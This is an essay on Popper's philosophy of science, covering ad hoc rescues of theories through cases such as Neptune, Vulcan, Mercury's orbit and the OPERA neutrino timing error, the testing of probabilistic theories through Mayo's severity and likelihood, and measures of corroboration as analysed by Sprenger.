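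The first time is longer, so turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern the two beams made when they met. Michelson and Morley found no shift of the expected size. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then independently suggested that bodies moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). Multiplying the first time by this factor makes it equal to the second. At 30 kilometres per second, the Earth's speed round the Sun, an 11-metre arm would shrink by about 55 millionths of a millimetre.

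Popper wrote in 1934 that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement with experiment. Grünbaum showed in 1959 that he was wrong. Suppose that the arms have different lengths, *L*₁ and *L*₂. Even with the contraction, the two round trips should then differ by

2(*L*₁ − *L*₂)/[*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)].

This difference depends on *v*, which should vary as the Earth spins and orbits the Sun. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for the variation and reported in 1932 that they had not found it. The contraction hypothesis was therefore testable, and by itself it failed the test. Giovanelli (2017), in *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction*, explains that defenders of the hypothesis could still add a second one, that clocks moving through the ether run slow. With both hypotheses, Lorentz's theory accounts for all the optical experiments that physicists cite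 in favour of Einstein's.

Popper admitted the mistake in a note, but said that the contraction hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's theory and so could still illustrate degrees of being ad hoc. Laymon (1980), in *Independent Testability*, disputes Grünbaum's correction, arguing that the two experiments do not differ enough to make the second an independent test.

If Grünbaum is right, Popper's rule still holds but is harder to apply than it looks. FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed their hypothesis around 1890, and nobody ran the experiment that counted against it until about forty years later. Anyone who calls a hypothesis ad hoc is guessing, perhaps wrongly, that nobody will deduce a new test from it.

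### An unseen planet, twice

By the 1840s Uranus was clearly straying from the path that astronomers had calculated with Newton's laws. Working separately, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws but gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and each calculated where an eighth would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position, on the first night he looked.

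Adams and Le Verrier introduced Neptune to remove a discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus, but their hypothesis also predicted where astronomers would find the new planet. Popper wants auxiliary hypotheses to do this, but his definitions of content don't capture it. Worrall (2003) explains in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, discussing Grünbaum's work, that they fail because the system with seven planets contradicts the system with eight. Popper's rule works better if we simply ask whether the change leads to a prediction we can test independently of the original discrepancy.

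Le Verrier used the same method again in 1859. Mercury's orbit turns by more than 500 arcseconds a century. He calculated that the pull of the other planets accounts for all but 38 of them, and later astronomers raised that remainder to 43. He proposed that one or more small bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, including two during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings.

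Vulcan was a good auxiliary hypothesis by Popper's standard because astronomers could look for it, as they had looked for Neptune. They can use his rule only to judge whether a change is worth testing. But the rule would have counted against Vulcan's believers if they had then claimed that it was a swarm of bodies too small to see.

The American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the theory instead. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If the exponent is 2 + *δ* instead of 2, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about π*δ* radians per revolution. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, so 43 arcseconds a century is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per revolution, which makes *δ* about 0.00000016. But the Moon goes round the Earth 1,337 times a century, so the same change would move the closest point of its orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds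 a century. Hall's change to *T* was therefore testable, and it failed too, because Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled out this extra movement.

Einstein hoped from 1907 that a new theory of gravitation would explain the 43 arcseconds. In 1913, he and Besso got only 18 from an early version, the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, according to *Excerpts from How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (Janssen and Renn, 2021). They had first got 1,821, and Einstein noted that he had checked this figure independently. Both then discovered the mistake, according to an editorial note from Princeton University Press, which publishes his papers.

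Einstein kept the *Entwurf* theory, which was reasonable if the alternative was Newton's. Newton's theory left all 43 arcseconds unexplained, while the *Entwurf* theory left 25. In late 1915, after finding other faults in the *Entwurf* theory, Einstein listed the wrong figure for Mercury among his reasons for abandoning it. He then used almost the same method to calculate 43 from his new equations. The failed prediction was already a criticism of the *Entwurf* theory in 1913, although it wasn't enough to decide the matter. It is harder to defend Einstein by Popper's standards for not publishing the wrong figure, because other people could not use it to criticise the theory.

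### Blaming the apparatus

In 2011 neutrinos seemed to beat light by 60 billionths of a second, which would have made them about one part in 40,000 too fast. This fitted badly with an observation from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star roughly 168,000 light years away reached the Earth within hours of its light. If they had been too fast by the same proportion, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The observation didn't settle the question, because a defender of the new result could reply that the neutrinos from the star had much less energy and might travel more slowly.

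In February 2012 the team announced two possible faults in its equipment, the loose cable and a problem with an oscillator used for the time stamps. According to Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012), the first would have made the neutrinos seem too fast, but the second would have made them seem too slow. People who only wanted to rescue relativity would have had no reason to mention the oscillator. When the researchers tightened the cable, data came through 60 billionths of a second earlier than they had assumed, according to Physics Today's *Bad wiring could be behind superluminal neutrino result* (2012). In June, CERN (2012) reported that four experiments at the Italian laboratory, including the original one, now measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

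Blaming the cable therefore satisfied Popper's rule, because it implied that tightening the connection would change the timing by a particular amount and that new measurements would give the ordinary speed.

Miller's result of 1925 took much longer to explain. On Mount Wilson in California, 1,734 metres above sea level, he measured a drift of about 10 kilometres per second, whereas a stationary ether should have given nearly 30. He suggested that the Earth drags the ether with it, but less at high altitudes. Eddington objected that astronomical observations on the mountain should then also differ from those at sea level. The mountain's height adds only about 0.03% to the distance from the Earth's centre, so a large effect there was surprising.

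Einstein wrote to the physicist Robert Millikan that if Miller was right, "the whole theory of relativity would go down like a house of cards". In January 1926 he said in a Berlin newspaper that he was ready to bet that Miller was wrong. Reichenbach also doubted Miller's result, but he thought it would refute only part of the theory. He had set out Einstein's theory as ten axioms, only one of which implied the result that Miller disputed. If Miller was right, Reichenbach said, physicists would have to change that axiom, which concerns how measuring rods behave, but could keep the rest. Einstein's answer is closer to the spirit of Popper's rules, because he said in advance that he would give up the whole theory.

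His bet resembles the third kind of rescue in that he doubted the experimenter before anyone had found an error, but he also suggested a specific source of error, differences in temperature, and told Miller about it. Other physicists looked for the drift with different equipment and did not find it, which is what Popper's rule requires of people who reject a repeatable result. In the 1950s Robert Shankland and his colleagues reanalysed Miller's data and attributed most of the effect to temperature. Giovanelli notes that most physicists, though not all, accept this explanation. For almost thirty years, physicists had good reason to reject Miller's conclusion without knowing what had gone wrong in his experiment.

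### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos thought Popper was wrong to judge theories one at a time. He proposed judging whole research programmes instead, each a series of theories that share a "hard core". In the Newtonian programme, the core consists of the laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, such as an assumption about how many planets there are, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, supporters of the programme change the belt and leave the core alone. Popper's supreme rule forbids protecting any statement from falsification, but Lakatos allows scientists to protect the core for as long as this leads to discoveries.

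He therefore assesses the changes they make:

- A programme is theoretically progressive if each change predicts some new fact.
- It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions also turn out to be correct.
- It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate facts that other people have discovered, or if their new predictions keep failing.

The Neptune hypothesis was both theoretically and empirically progressive, while the Vulcan hypothesis was only theoretically progressive. Lakatos imagined astronomers before Einstein who find that a planet strays from its predicted path. They suggest an unseen planet, and when nobody finds it, they suggest a cloud of dust. Each suggestion is testable and fails, but the astronomers don't give up Newton's theory. Le Verrier's successors behaved similarly.

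The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Alan Musgrave, that a degenerating programme can recover and Lakatos doesn't say how long its supporters may wait. His standards therefore never require anyone to give up a programme, and any deadline he added would be arbitrary, since the programme might recover a year later.

The history of astronomy supports Feyerabend on this. Astronomers had known since the 1820s that Uranus did not fit their tables, so a twenty-year limit would have made them abandon Newton's theory shortly before Galle found Neptune. The problem with Mercury lasted 56 years, from 1859 to 1915, and that time the theory was at fault. No time limit would have given the right answer in both cases.

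Lakatos accepted that there was no deadline for giving up a degenerating programme. He replied that people may rationally stay with one as long as they admit how badly it is doing. His standards then only measure how well a programme has done so far, which may be enough for comparing two programmes at a given time. By the end of 1915 Einstein's programme had explained Mercury's orbit and Newton's had not, and anyone could see this without deciding when Newtonians should have given up. But a scientist can't use these standards to decide whether to spend another ten years looking for Vulcan.

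### Few good explanations

Deutsch accepts the Duhem–Quine thesis that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is at fault, and that there are always countless consistent ways to assign the blame. But he denies that this creates a problem for science, because scientists choose only among good explanations of what went wrong. He says they typically have one or none, and that things are going very well if they have two.

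In 2012, for example, people could have blamed the neutrino result on relativity, on the clocks or on the distance between the laboratories. The loose cable was a good explanation, and nobody produced a good one that involved new laws of physics. Under Deutsch's version of the rule against ad hoc rescues, anyone who says that an apparent flaw in a theory isn't real has to explain why, and other people can then criticise this explanation like any other. Blaming "some error or other" doesn't meet that standard, because it could excuse any result.

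This describes the neutrino case well, but Deutsch's claim that good explanations are few is about the explanations people have thought of so far. It gives them no way to tell what made a prediction fail when they haven't thought of a good explanation, as with Mercury's orbit after the search for Vulcan failed. In his terms, Newton's theory was then problematic but not refuted.

Sometimes there are two candidates that blame different things. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger kept Newton's law and attributed Mercury's extra motion to dust near the Sun. Such dust does exist, and it reflects a faint glow that people can see after sunset. Many astronomers found his explanation satisfactory. Einstein's theory of 1915 blamed Newton's law instead, and gave the extra motion per revolution as

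6π*GM*/[*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)],

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is half the length of Mercury's orbit and *e* measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. Astronomers already knew all of these quantities, and they give 43 arcseconds a century with nothing left to adjust. Seeliger, on the other hand, could choose how dense the dust was in different places so as to get the right answer. Deutsch's preference for explanations that are hard to vary therefore favours Einstein's, even before any further test. The dust was also open to a test of its own. In 1919 Harold Jeffreys argued that enough dust to move Mercury's orbit by the required amount would reflect far more sunlight than astronomers actually see.

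## How can a theory that predicts only probabilities be tested?

Einstein's theory gives a definite figure for Mercury's orbit, so observing a different figure would contradict it, given the auxiliary hypotheses. Many theories predict probabilities instead. Genetics gives the probability that a child inherits a disease, and quantum theory gives the probability that an atom decays within the next hour. Such theories are awkward for Popper because they seem to have no potential falsifiers.

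Suppose that, according to a theory, a coin lands heads with probability 0.5, independently on each toss. Someone tosses it 1,000 times and gets 1,000 heads. Under the theory, this result has a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹, which is tiny but not zero. Repeating the experiment can't contradict the theory either, because a hundred such runs amount to one run of 100,000 tosses, and 100,000 heads also has a probability above zero. Popper concludes that no finite number of basic statements can contradict a statement of probability. By his own definition, the coin theory therefore has no empirical content. Yet physicists use such theories with great success and know when to drop one. Popper admitted that this looked like "a fatal blow" to his views on method.

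### Popper's rule

If physicists could appeal to chance without restriction, they could explain anything. Popper imagines someone who says that there is no law of gravity and that particles move at random. If the universe lasts long enough, all the particles in some region will almost certainly happen to move for a time as if gravity were pulling on them, and we may be living in such a region at such a time. The same story would explain any other regularity equally well.

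Popper therefore proposes that scientists decide never to explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. They should treat a probabilistic theory as falsified if they can reproduce a deviation that it makes extremely improbable. A single freak result isn't enough. All the air in a flask might gather in one half for a moment, but physicists who saw this couldn't make it happen again, and so couldn't tell whether they had observed it correctly.

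Now suppose that the 1,000 tosses give 540 heads. If the probability of heads is *p*, the number of heads in *n* tosses averages *np*, and its standard deviation, which measures how widely it typically varies, is

√[*np*(1 − *p*)].

If *p* = 0.5, the standard deviation for 1,000 tosses is √250, or about 15.8, so 540 heads is about 2.5 standard deviations above the expected 500. The chance of 540 heads or more is about 1 in 160. Under Popper's rule, this one run doesn't refute the theory. The chance that two runs both give at least 540 heads is about 1 in 26,000. If the surplus turns up whenever anyone tosses the coin, scientists should reject 0.5, although logically it may still be true.

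The decision to neglect small probabilities is a convention, and so is the choice of how small they must be. A 5% test rejects a hypothesis when the result is among the most extreme outcomes, which together have a probability of about 5% if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is that a coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads, a 5% test on 1,000 tosses accepts anything from 469 to 531 heads, so 540 fails. A 1% test accepts anything from 459 to 541, so 540 just passes.

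Popper answers that the exact limit hardly matters when the numbers are large enough. Take 10²⁰ molecules of air, each equally likely to be in either half of a flask. A 5% limit lets the proportion in the left half differ from 0.5 by about 1 part in 10¹⁰, and a one-in-a-million limit lets it differ by about two and a half times as much. No instrument would detect either difference. With 1,000 coin tosses, however, the same two limits allow differences of 0.031 and 0.077, so 540 heads would count against the theory under the first limit but not under the second. Popper later conceded in a note that cases less extreme than the gas need "very subtle statistical methods". In another note he mentioned a new solution by the philosopher Donald Gillies, who also links probability to experience through a falsifying rule and criticises the standard theory of statistical testing.

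Scientists also have to decide which feature of the result to test. Under the 0.5 theory, every particular sequence of 1,000 heads and tails is as improbable as 1,000 heads. Even the most likely count, 500 heads, has a probability of only 2.5%. So a low probability doesn't by itself count against a theory. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) makes this point in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, against people who reduce Popper's rule to rejecting any theory that makes the data improbable. Popper advises summarizing the record by a feature, such as the number of heads, for which the theory makes a precise prediction with high probability. Deutsch adds that scientists must choose the summary independently of the results, because every finite sequence looks odd by some standard.

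### Testing one theory and ranking two

A rival theory says that the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. It does badly too:

| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected heads in 1,000 tosses | 500 | 600 |
| Standard deviation | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Results that pass a 5% test | 469 to 531 | 570 to 630 |
| Distance of 540 from the expected number | 2.5 standard deviations | 3.9 standard deviations |

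A 5% test rejects both theories. But people can also compare their likelihoods, meaning the probability that each theory gives to the data. The ratio is

(0.5⁵⁴⁰ × 0.5⁴⁶⁰)/(0.6⁵⁴⁰ × 0.4⁴⁶⁰) ≈ 66,

so the result was about 66 times as probable if 0.5 is right as it was if 0.6 is right.

These findings are consistent. The test shows that 540 heads would be surprising on either theory, and the ratio shows that it would be much more surprising on one than on the other. A ranking puts one theory first even if all of them fit badly. If there had been 700 heads, the ratio would have favoured 0.6 by more than 10²⁶ to 1, even though 700 is more than six standard deviations from what 0.6 predicts. A theory that nobody listed may also do better than either. A probability of 0.54 beats 0.5 by about 25 to 1 on the actual result, although it has an unfair advantage because someone chose it after seeing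 the data.

A probability of 0.5 makes all sequences of tosses equally probable, so the full record of tosses can't test it until someone picks out a feature of the record. But the full record can still be used to compare 0.5 with 0.6, and it gives the same ratio of 66 as the number of heads does.

Mayo concludes that reporting one hypothesis as more likely than another doesn't falsify anything. She notes that Richard Royall, a leading advocate of likelihood comparisons, agrees that they aren't evidence against either hypothesis, since both may be false.

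*Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (Lee and Pawitan, 2020) argues that likelihood is nevertheless what Popper needed. Likelihood measures how well a hypothesis fits the data without giving the hypothesis a probability. It includes ordinary falsification as a special case, since one white raven reduces the likelihood of "All ravens are black" to zero. The paper also recommends confidence intervals. A 95% interval contains roughly the values that a 5% test would not reject. If all ten ravens observed are black, the interval for the proportion of black ravens runs from 0.69 to 1, and if a thousand are observed and all are black, it runs from 0.996 to 1. For the coin, the interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.57, which excludes both rivals, so it provides the test that the ratio lacks.

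Popper thought that likelihood, a measure introduced by the statistician Ronald Fisher, could be high merely because the evidence was imprecise. For example, the hypothesis that the next throw of a die is a six has the highest possible likelihood given either the report that the throw is even or the report that it isn't a two. He therefore wanted a measure of corroboration that also depends on how precise the evidence is.

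### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo accepts Popper's demand for severe tests but thinks he never worked out how to tell whether a test is severe. Popper once wrote to her that he regretted not having studied statistics. In *Excursion 2 Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018), she keeps his idea that a false claim would probably fail a severe test, but requires people to specify how the claim might be false and to work out how likely the test was to detect that error. If the data would probably have agreed with the claim even if it were false, the agreement isn't evidence for it.

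A test can be severe without any numbers. Biologists used to hold that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. But the agents that cause kuru, a fatal brain disease of the Fore people of New Guinea, and similar diseases seemed to consist of protein alone. Mayo explains that such agents survived boiling, ultraviolet light and hospital disinfectants, which are known to destroy viruses and bacteria. If the agents had contained nucleic acid, at least one of these treatments should have destroyed them, so the claim that they contained none had a good chance of failing.

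With the coin, the requirement becomes a calculation. Take the claim that the probability of heads is below 0.6:

1. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.6 or more.
2. If it is exactly 0.6, the chance of getting more than 540 heads is over 99.99%. If it is higher than 0.6, the chance is greater still.
3. So if the claim were false, the tosses would almost certainly have agreed with it less well than they did.
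4. The claim has therefore passed a severe test.

The claim that the probability is below 0.55 also agrees with 540 heads, but it has passed a much weaker test. If the probability were 0.55, there would be more than 540 heads only about 73% of the time, so a result this favourable to the claim could easily have occurred even if the claim were false. These percentages describe how well the test detects errors, not how probable it is that the claims are true.

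Both theories failed, but the same tosses support the more modest conclusion that the probability is above 0.5 and below 0.6. Neither the 5% test nor the ratio of 66 gave scientists this conclusion. The claim that the probability is above 0.5 passes with a severity of about 99%.

How people obtained the data also matters, as it did with the researcher who published one formula out of 200. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times in each of ten series and reports only the series with the most heads, that series has about a 6% chance of containing at least 540 heads, ten times the chance for a single series. Mayo quotes the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had to retract 58 papers. The committee listed repeating an experiment until it works among the practices that make a hypothesis immune to the facts.

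Mayo thinks that her account requires giving up part of Popper's. To call a test severe is to say that it would probably detect an error. This is a claim about the method's reliability, and Popper says that nobody can justify such claims. Mayo is content to call her view a kind of induction. Popper could reply that "this test would detect an error" is also a conjecture, open to criticism. In the coin example, it depends on the assumption that the tosses are independent, which people can test. This reply is consistent, but it makes the severity of a test as conjectural as the theory under test, and Mayo wants more than that.

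### Checking the model itself

Bayesian statisticians give each hypothesis a prior probability, then use the data to revise it. If they consider only 0.5 and 0.6 for the chance of heads, with equal priors, then after 540 heads they will give 0.5 a probability of about 98.5%. A 5% test rejects 0.5 on the same data, but the Bayesian calculation favors it because it assumes that one of the two values must be right.

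The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, use Bayesian methods but reject this way of choosing between models. They think that no list of models is ever likely to contain the exact truth, particularly in social science. They use Bayes' theorem only within a model, to estimate its unknown quantities, and then test the model in a way that they consider close to Popper's:

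1. Assume a model, including a prior, and fit it to the data.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many new data sets of the same size.
3. Choose a feature that would reveal an error that matters, and compare the real data with the simulations.
4. If the real data look very different, find out how the model fails and change it.

For the coin, the model might be that all tosses are independent and have the same unknown probability of heads. Fitting it to 540 heads gives a probability close to 0.54. A useful check is to count how often the coin switches between heads and tails. Counting heads again would be useless, because the model was fitted to that number. About 95% of the simulations would have roughly 465 to 530 switches. If the real record had only 350, the tosses would clearly not be independent, whatever the probability of heads.

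That discovery would also change the earlier verdict. If each toss tends to repeat the one before, the number of heads varies more, with a standard deviation of about 21.5 for a coin that switches 35% of the time. A surplus of 40 heads is then less than two standard deviations, so a 5% test no longer rejects a long-run frequency of 0.5. The prediction failed partly because an auxiliary hypothesis was false, and the check identified which one.

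Gelman and Shalizi describe how this worked in their research on American voters. They first assumed that income affected people's votes equally strongly in every state. Graphs comparing the survey data with the fitted model showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect vary. The new model showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

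Such a check doesn't require a rival theory, which puts Gelman and Shalizi closer to Popper than to Lakatos or Deutsch. They admit that with enough data they could reject any model they use. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.501 would almost certainly fail a test of fairness at the 5% level after ten million tosses, though so small a bias would matter to few gamblers. Gelman and Shalizi want to know whether a model is wrong in a way that undermines the conclusions they draw from it. For Popper, who wants to know whether a theory is true, even a tiny reproducible deviation counts against it.

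### Deutsch's objection

Deutsch thinks that none of this can make a theory of pure chance acceptable as a fundamental account of nature. He calls theories that assign probabilities to random events "stochastic", and argues as follows:

1. No statement about what actually happens follows from a statement of probability. Observed frequencies can differ from the probabilities in any finite run, and nobody ever completes an infinite one.
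2. To test a stochastic theory, scientists therefore need an extra rule. It tells them to treat the theory as having a problem when the frequencies differ significantly from the stated probabilities.
3. This rule says how scientists should react. It doesn't describe nature, so it can't be part of an explanation of what happens.
4. Adding it to scientific method would be ad hoc. If the theory leaves a result unexplained, it already has a problem. If it doesn't, nobody can create one by declaring that there is one.

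Deutsch still allows stochastic theories as approximations. Dice players can treat throws as random because there is a good explanation of why this works, namely that human muscles can't control a throw finely enough to choose the result. On this view, "heads with probability 0.5" is a convenient substitute for a complicated description of how the hand and the air move the coin.

A defender of statistical testing can accept the first two steps, as Popper did, and deny that the rule is ad hoc. Popper objected to ad hoc hypotheses because they protect theories from refutation. This rule exposes theories to refutation, and it applies equally to all stochastic theories. The rule does prescribe conduct, but so do Deutsch's own rules against bad explanations.

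The defender can also ask how Deutsch would recognise an unexplained result without such a rule. If a coin is supposed to be fair, 510 heads in 1,000 tosses need no special explanation, but 700 do. A surplus becomes a problem somewhere in between, and the standard deviation gives a reason to put the boundary nearer 530 than 600. Deutsch would again tell people who disagree to repeat the experiment, but they would still need to judge the new results.

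His point about circularity is stronger. A defender who is asked why anyone should trust a 5% test will say that it rejects a true hypothesis only about one time in twenty. But this is another statement of probability, and it doesn't logically rule out a long series of wrong rejections. Popper recognised the same circle in attempts to define probability by long runs, since only "almost all" long runs have frequencies close to the probability, and "almost all" here means "very probably". At some point the defender has to decide to neglect a small probability, as scientists decide to accept a basic statement.

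Even if Deutsch is right that a stochastic theory can't be a good fundamental explanation, nature could still contain chance. If atomic decay really is random, his standards would prevent physicists from ever accepting the true theory of it as fundamental. He doesn't think they face this problem, because Everettian quantum theory is deterministic. His alternative therefore depends on whether that theory can account for the frequencies physicists observe without also assuming a rule about probabilities.

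## What does it mean to accept the surviving theory?

People often say that physicists accepted Einstein's theory of gravitation after the eclipse of 1919. On Popper's view, this can't mean that they found it to be true or probable. But one of his rules is that once a hypothesis has stood up to tests, scientists may not drop it without a good reason, whereas they may drop an untested guess on a whim.

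### A report on past tests

*Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration* (Sprenger, 2015) quotes a later passage in which Popper defines a theory's degree of corroboration as a concise report on the theory at a particular time. The report covers how well the theory solves its problems, how testable it is, how severe its tests were and how it stood up to them. Popper calls it a report of "past performance", so it is not a prediction about the next test.

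Agreement with the accepted observations is not enough to corroborate a theory, because people can easily construct any number of theories that agree with them. The number of successes doesn't determine how well a theory is corroborated either. People have seen far more black crows than they have measured electrons, but Popper considers the American physicist Robert Millikan's value for the electron's charge better corroborated than "All crows are black", because Millikan gave a definite number that every careful measurement might have contradicted. Repeating a test adds less corroboration each time, unless scientists apply the theory to something new.

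A theory's degree of corroboration is always relative to a date. Newton's theory was very well corroborated in late 1846, just after Galle found Neptune, but not in 1920, and both appraisals are correct. Truth does not change over time in this way, so if Newton's theory is false, it was already false in 1846, despite its success. Popper therefore rejects any definition of truth as success.

Popper also denies that corroboration is a kind of probability, using the throw of a die as an example. The probability of "six" is 1/6, and the probability of "not a six" is 5/6. If someone reports that the number is even, the probability of "six" rises to 1/3 and that of "not a six" falls to 2/3. The report supports "six" and counts against "not a six", but "not a six" is still twice as probable. If corroboration were probability, the report would corroborate "not a six" more strongly than "six", even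 though it counts against it.

This argument shows that the probability of a statement differs from the support a piece of evidence gives it. It doesn't rule out using probabilities to measure that support, and Popper went on to propose a way of doing so.

### Popper's formula

Let *h* be a hypothesis, *e* the result of a test and *b* the background knowledge. Popper's measure is

C(*h*, *e*, *b*) = [p(*e*|*hb*) − p(*e*|*b*)] / [p(*e*|*hb*) − p(*eh*|*b*) + p(*e*|*b*)].

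Here p(*e*|*hb*) is the probability of the result given both the hypothesis and the background knowledge, and p(*e*|*b*) is its probability given the background knowledge alone. The numerator is how much the hypothesis raises the probability of the result. If the hypothesis makes no difference, C is 0. If it rules the result out, p(*e*|*hb*) and p(*eh*|*b*) are both 0, so C is −1.

Suppose someone has hidden a key in one of ten boxes, all equally likely. The hypothesis is that the key is in box 3, so p(*h*|*b*) = 0.1. A truthful friend who knows where the key is will answer one question. We could ask whether it is in box 3 or 4, or whether it is in one of boxes 1 to 8. The hypothesis predicts "yes" to both questions, so p(*e*|*hb*) = 1 and p(*eh*|*b*) = 0.1. If the answer is "yes", the results are:

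| Question | Probability of "yes" beforehand | C | Chance of "yes" if the key isn't in box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in box 3 or 4? | 0.2 | 0.8/1.1 ≈ 0.73 | 1/9 ≈ 11% |
| Is it in one of boxes 1 to 8? | 0.8 | 0.2/1.7 ≈ 0.12 | 7/9 ≈ 78% |

The hypothesis passes either way, but its success on the first question is more surprising and counts for much more. The last column shows that this question was also the more severe test, because a false hypothesis would probably have failed it.

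The formula doesn't show whether someone tried to find an error or reported only the successes, as the researcher with 200 formulas did. Popper therefore says that C measures corroboration only if *e* reports the results of sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis, and that no formula can express sincerity. He thought the exact formula was unimportant. He cared about the conditions that a good formula should satisfy, and the fact that one formula could satisfy them all.

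### Can one number reward both success and boldness?

Popper wanted bold theories to be capable of more corroboration than cautious ones. His formula allows this in one way, because the maximum value of C is 1 − p(*h*|*b*). "The key is in box 3" can reach 0.9, but "The key is in one of boxes 1 to 5" can reach only 0.5, whatever our friend says.

But Sprenger points out that if two hypotheses make the same successful prediction with the same confidence, C is higher for the one that was more probable beforehand. This is sometimes the right result, as when one hypothesis is padded with an irrelevant claim like the one about Jeffreys's middle name. For example, adding "and the next toss of this coin will land heads" to "The key is in box 3" halves the hypothesis's probability. After a "yes" to the question about boxes 3 and 4, C is 0.70 for the padded hypothesis and 0.73 for the original.

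C gives a less welcome result when the more probable hypothesis is just vaguer. Compare "The key is in box 4" with "The key is in box 1, 2 or 3", and suppose our friend says the key is in one of boxes 1 to 5. Both hypotheses predicted this answer, but C is higher for the vague one (0.42) than for the precise one (0.36).

Sprenger proves that the trouble doesn't come from Popper's particular formula. He considers every measure that depends only on p(*e*|*h*), p(*e*) and p(*h*), leaving the background knowledge unstated, and asks whether it can meet these conditions:

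- **Prediction.** Take two hypotheses that can't both be true. If the first makes the evidence at least as probable as the second does, and the evidence is no more probable if the first is false than if the second is false, the first is better corroborated, provided that at least one of these comparisons isn't a tie.
- **Irrelevant evidence.** Evidence that has nothing to do with the hypothesis or with the other evidence changes nothing.
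- **Padding.** If a hypothesis implies the evidence, adding an irrelevant claim to it doesn't increase its corroboration.
- **Boldness.** Sometimes the less probable of two hypotheses that predict the evidence equally well is better corroborated. A weaker version requires only that it sometimes does at least as well.

Sprenger first shows that no such measure can satisfy both the prediction condition and even the weaker version of the boldness condition. In the box example, the chance of a "yes" about boxes 1 to 5 is 2/7, or 29%, if the key isn't in boxes 1 to 3, and 4/9, or 44%, if it isn't in box 4. The prediction condition therefore favours the vague hypothesis. Sprenger shows that whenever two incompatible hypotheses predict a success equally well, the condition favours the one that was more probable beforehand.

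The vague hypothesis passed the more severe test here. If it had been false, it would have failed 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the precise one. Popper usually treats high content and severe testing as going together, since a theory that rules out more can fail in more ways. That is true across all possible tests taken together, but not in every individual test.

The second result is that no such measure can satisfy the conditions about irrelevant evidence, padding and boldness together. If irrelevant evidence changes nothing, every successful prediction can be treated like one that the hypothesis implies, and for those predictions padding mustn't help. But a padded hypothesis can have exactly the same probability as a bold one, so a measure that uses only probabilities can't give credit for boldness without also giving it for padding. Popper's demand that a new theory should start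 from a unifying idea separates the two cases, but the three probabilities don't show whether a theory meets that demand.

Sprenger sees four ways to respond. Philosophers could drop one of the conditions, which he thinks would be arbitrary. They could split corroboration into several concepts, but he doesn't see what those concepts would be. They could give up on measuring it, or look for a measure that uses more than the three probabilities. He prefers the last option, and suggests comparing a hypothesis with its best rival instead of with everything else that might be true. If a coin lands heads 53% of the time, for example, the corroboration of "The probability is 0.5" shouldn't depend on how badly "The probability is 0.99" predicts this.

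Popper can't dismiss the results as being about a formula he thought unimportant, because Sprenger derives the conditions on irrelevant evidence and padding, and part of the condition on prediction, from Popper's own list. But splitting the concept seems easier than Sprenger suggests. Popper's verbal definition already lists a theory's testability separately from the severity of its tests and from their results, and scientists can report all three without combining them into one number.

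### Laws with a probability of zero

The key had a probability of 0.1 of being in box 3, but Popper thinks a universal law has a probability of zero, at least in an infinite universe. One argument for this treats a law as an endless list of cases. If each swan has an independent probability of 0.99 of being white, the probability that 1,000 swans are all white is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and it keeps falling towards zero as the number of swans grows. Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, argues that if Popper is right about this, his measure of corroboration can't be applied to universal laws. Popper's definition of testability in terms of content has a similar problem.

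The usual rules of probability define p(*e*|*hb*) as p(*eh*|*b*)/p(*h*|*b*), which is 0/0 for a law with zero probability. Popper knew this, and worked out a version of probability theory in which p(*e*|*hb*) is 1 whenever the result follows from the law and the background knowledge. Since p(*eh*|*b*) is then 0, his measure becomes

[p(*e*|*hb*) − p(*e*|*b*)] / [p(*e*|*hb*) + p(*e*|*b*)].

For a result that the law implies and that had a probability of 0.2 beforehand, the score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. So Popper can calculate a score, but the law's content no longer affects it. "All planets move in circles" and "All planets move in ellipses" have the same maximum score of 1, although Popper considers the circle law more testable. If two laws are tested against the same evidence, the one that makes it more probable scores higher. This is the same as ranking them by likelihood, which Popper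 thought inadequate.

Popper could avoid the problem by giving up the claim that laws have zero probability. In *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, Contessa challenges two of the three assumptions in what he takes to be Popper's main argument for that claim. People who accept induction will reject the assumption that each swan's colour is independent of the others', because they think seeing many white swans makes the next one more likely to be white. In *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws*, Rowbottom (2006) replies that Popper's argument against equating corroboration with probability doesn't require an infinite universe, only that some universal laws have zero probability given any finite evidence.

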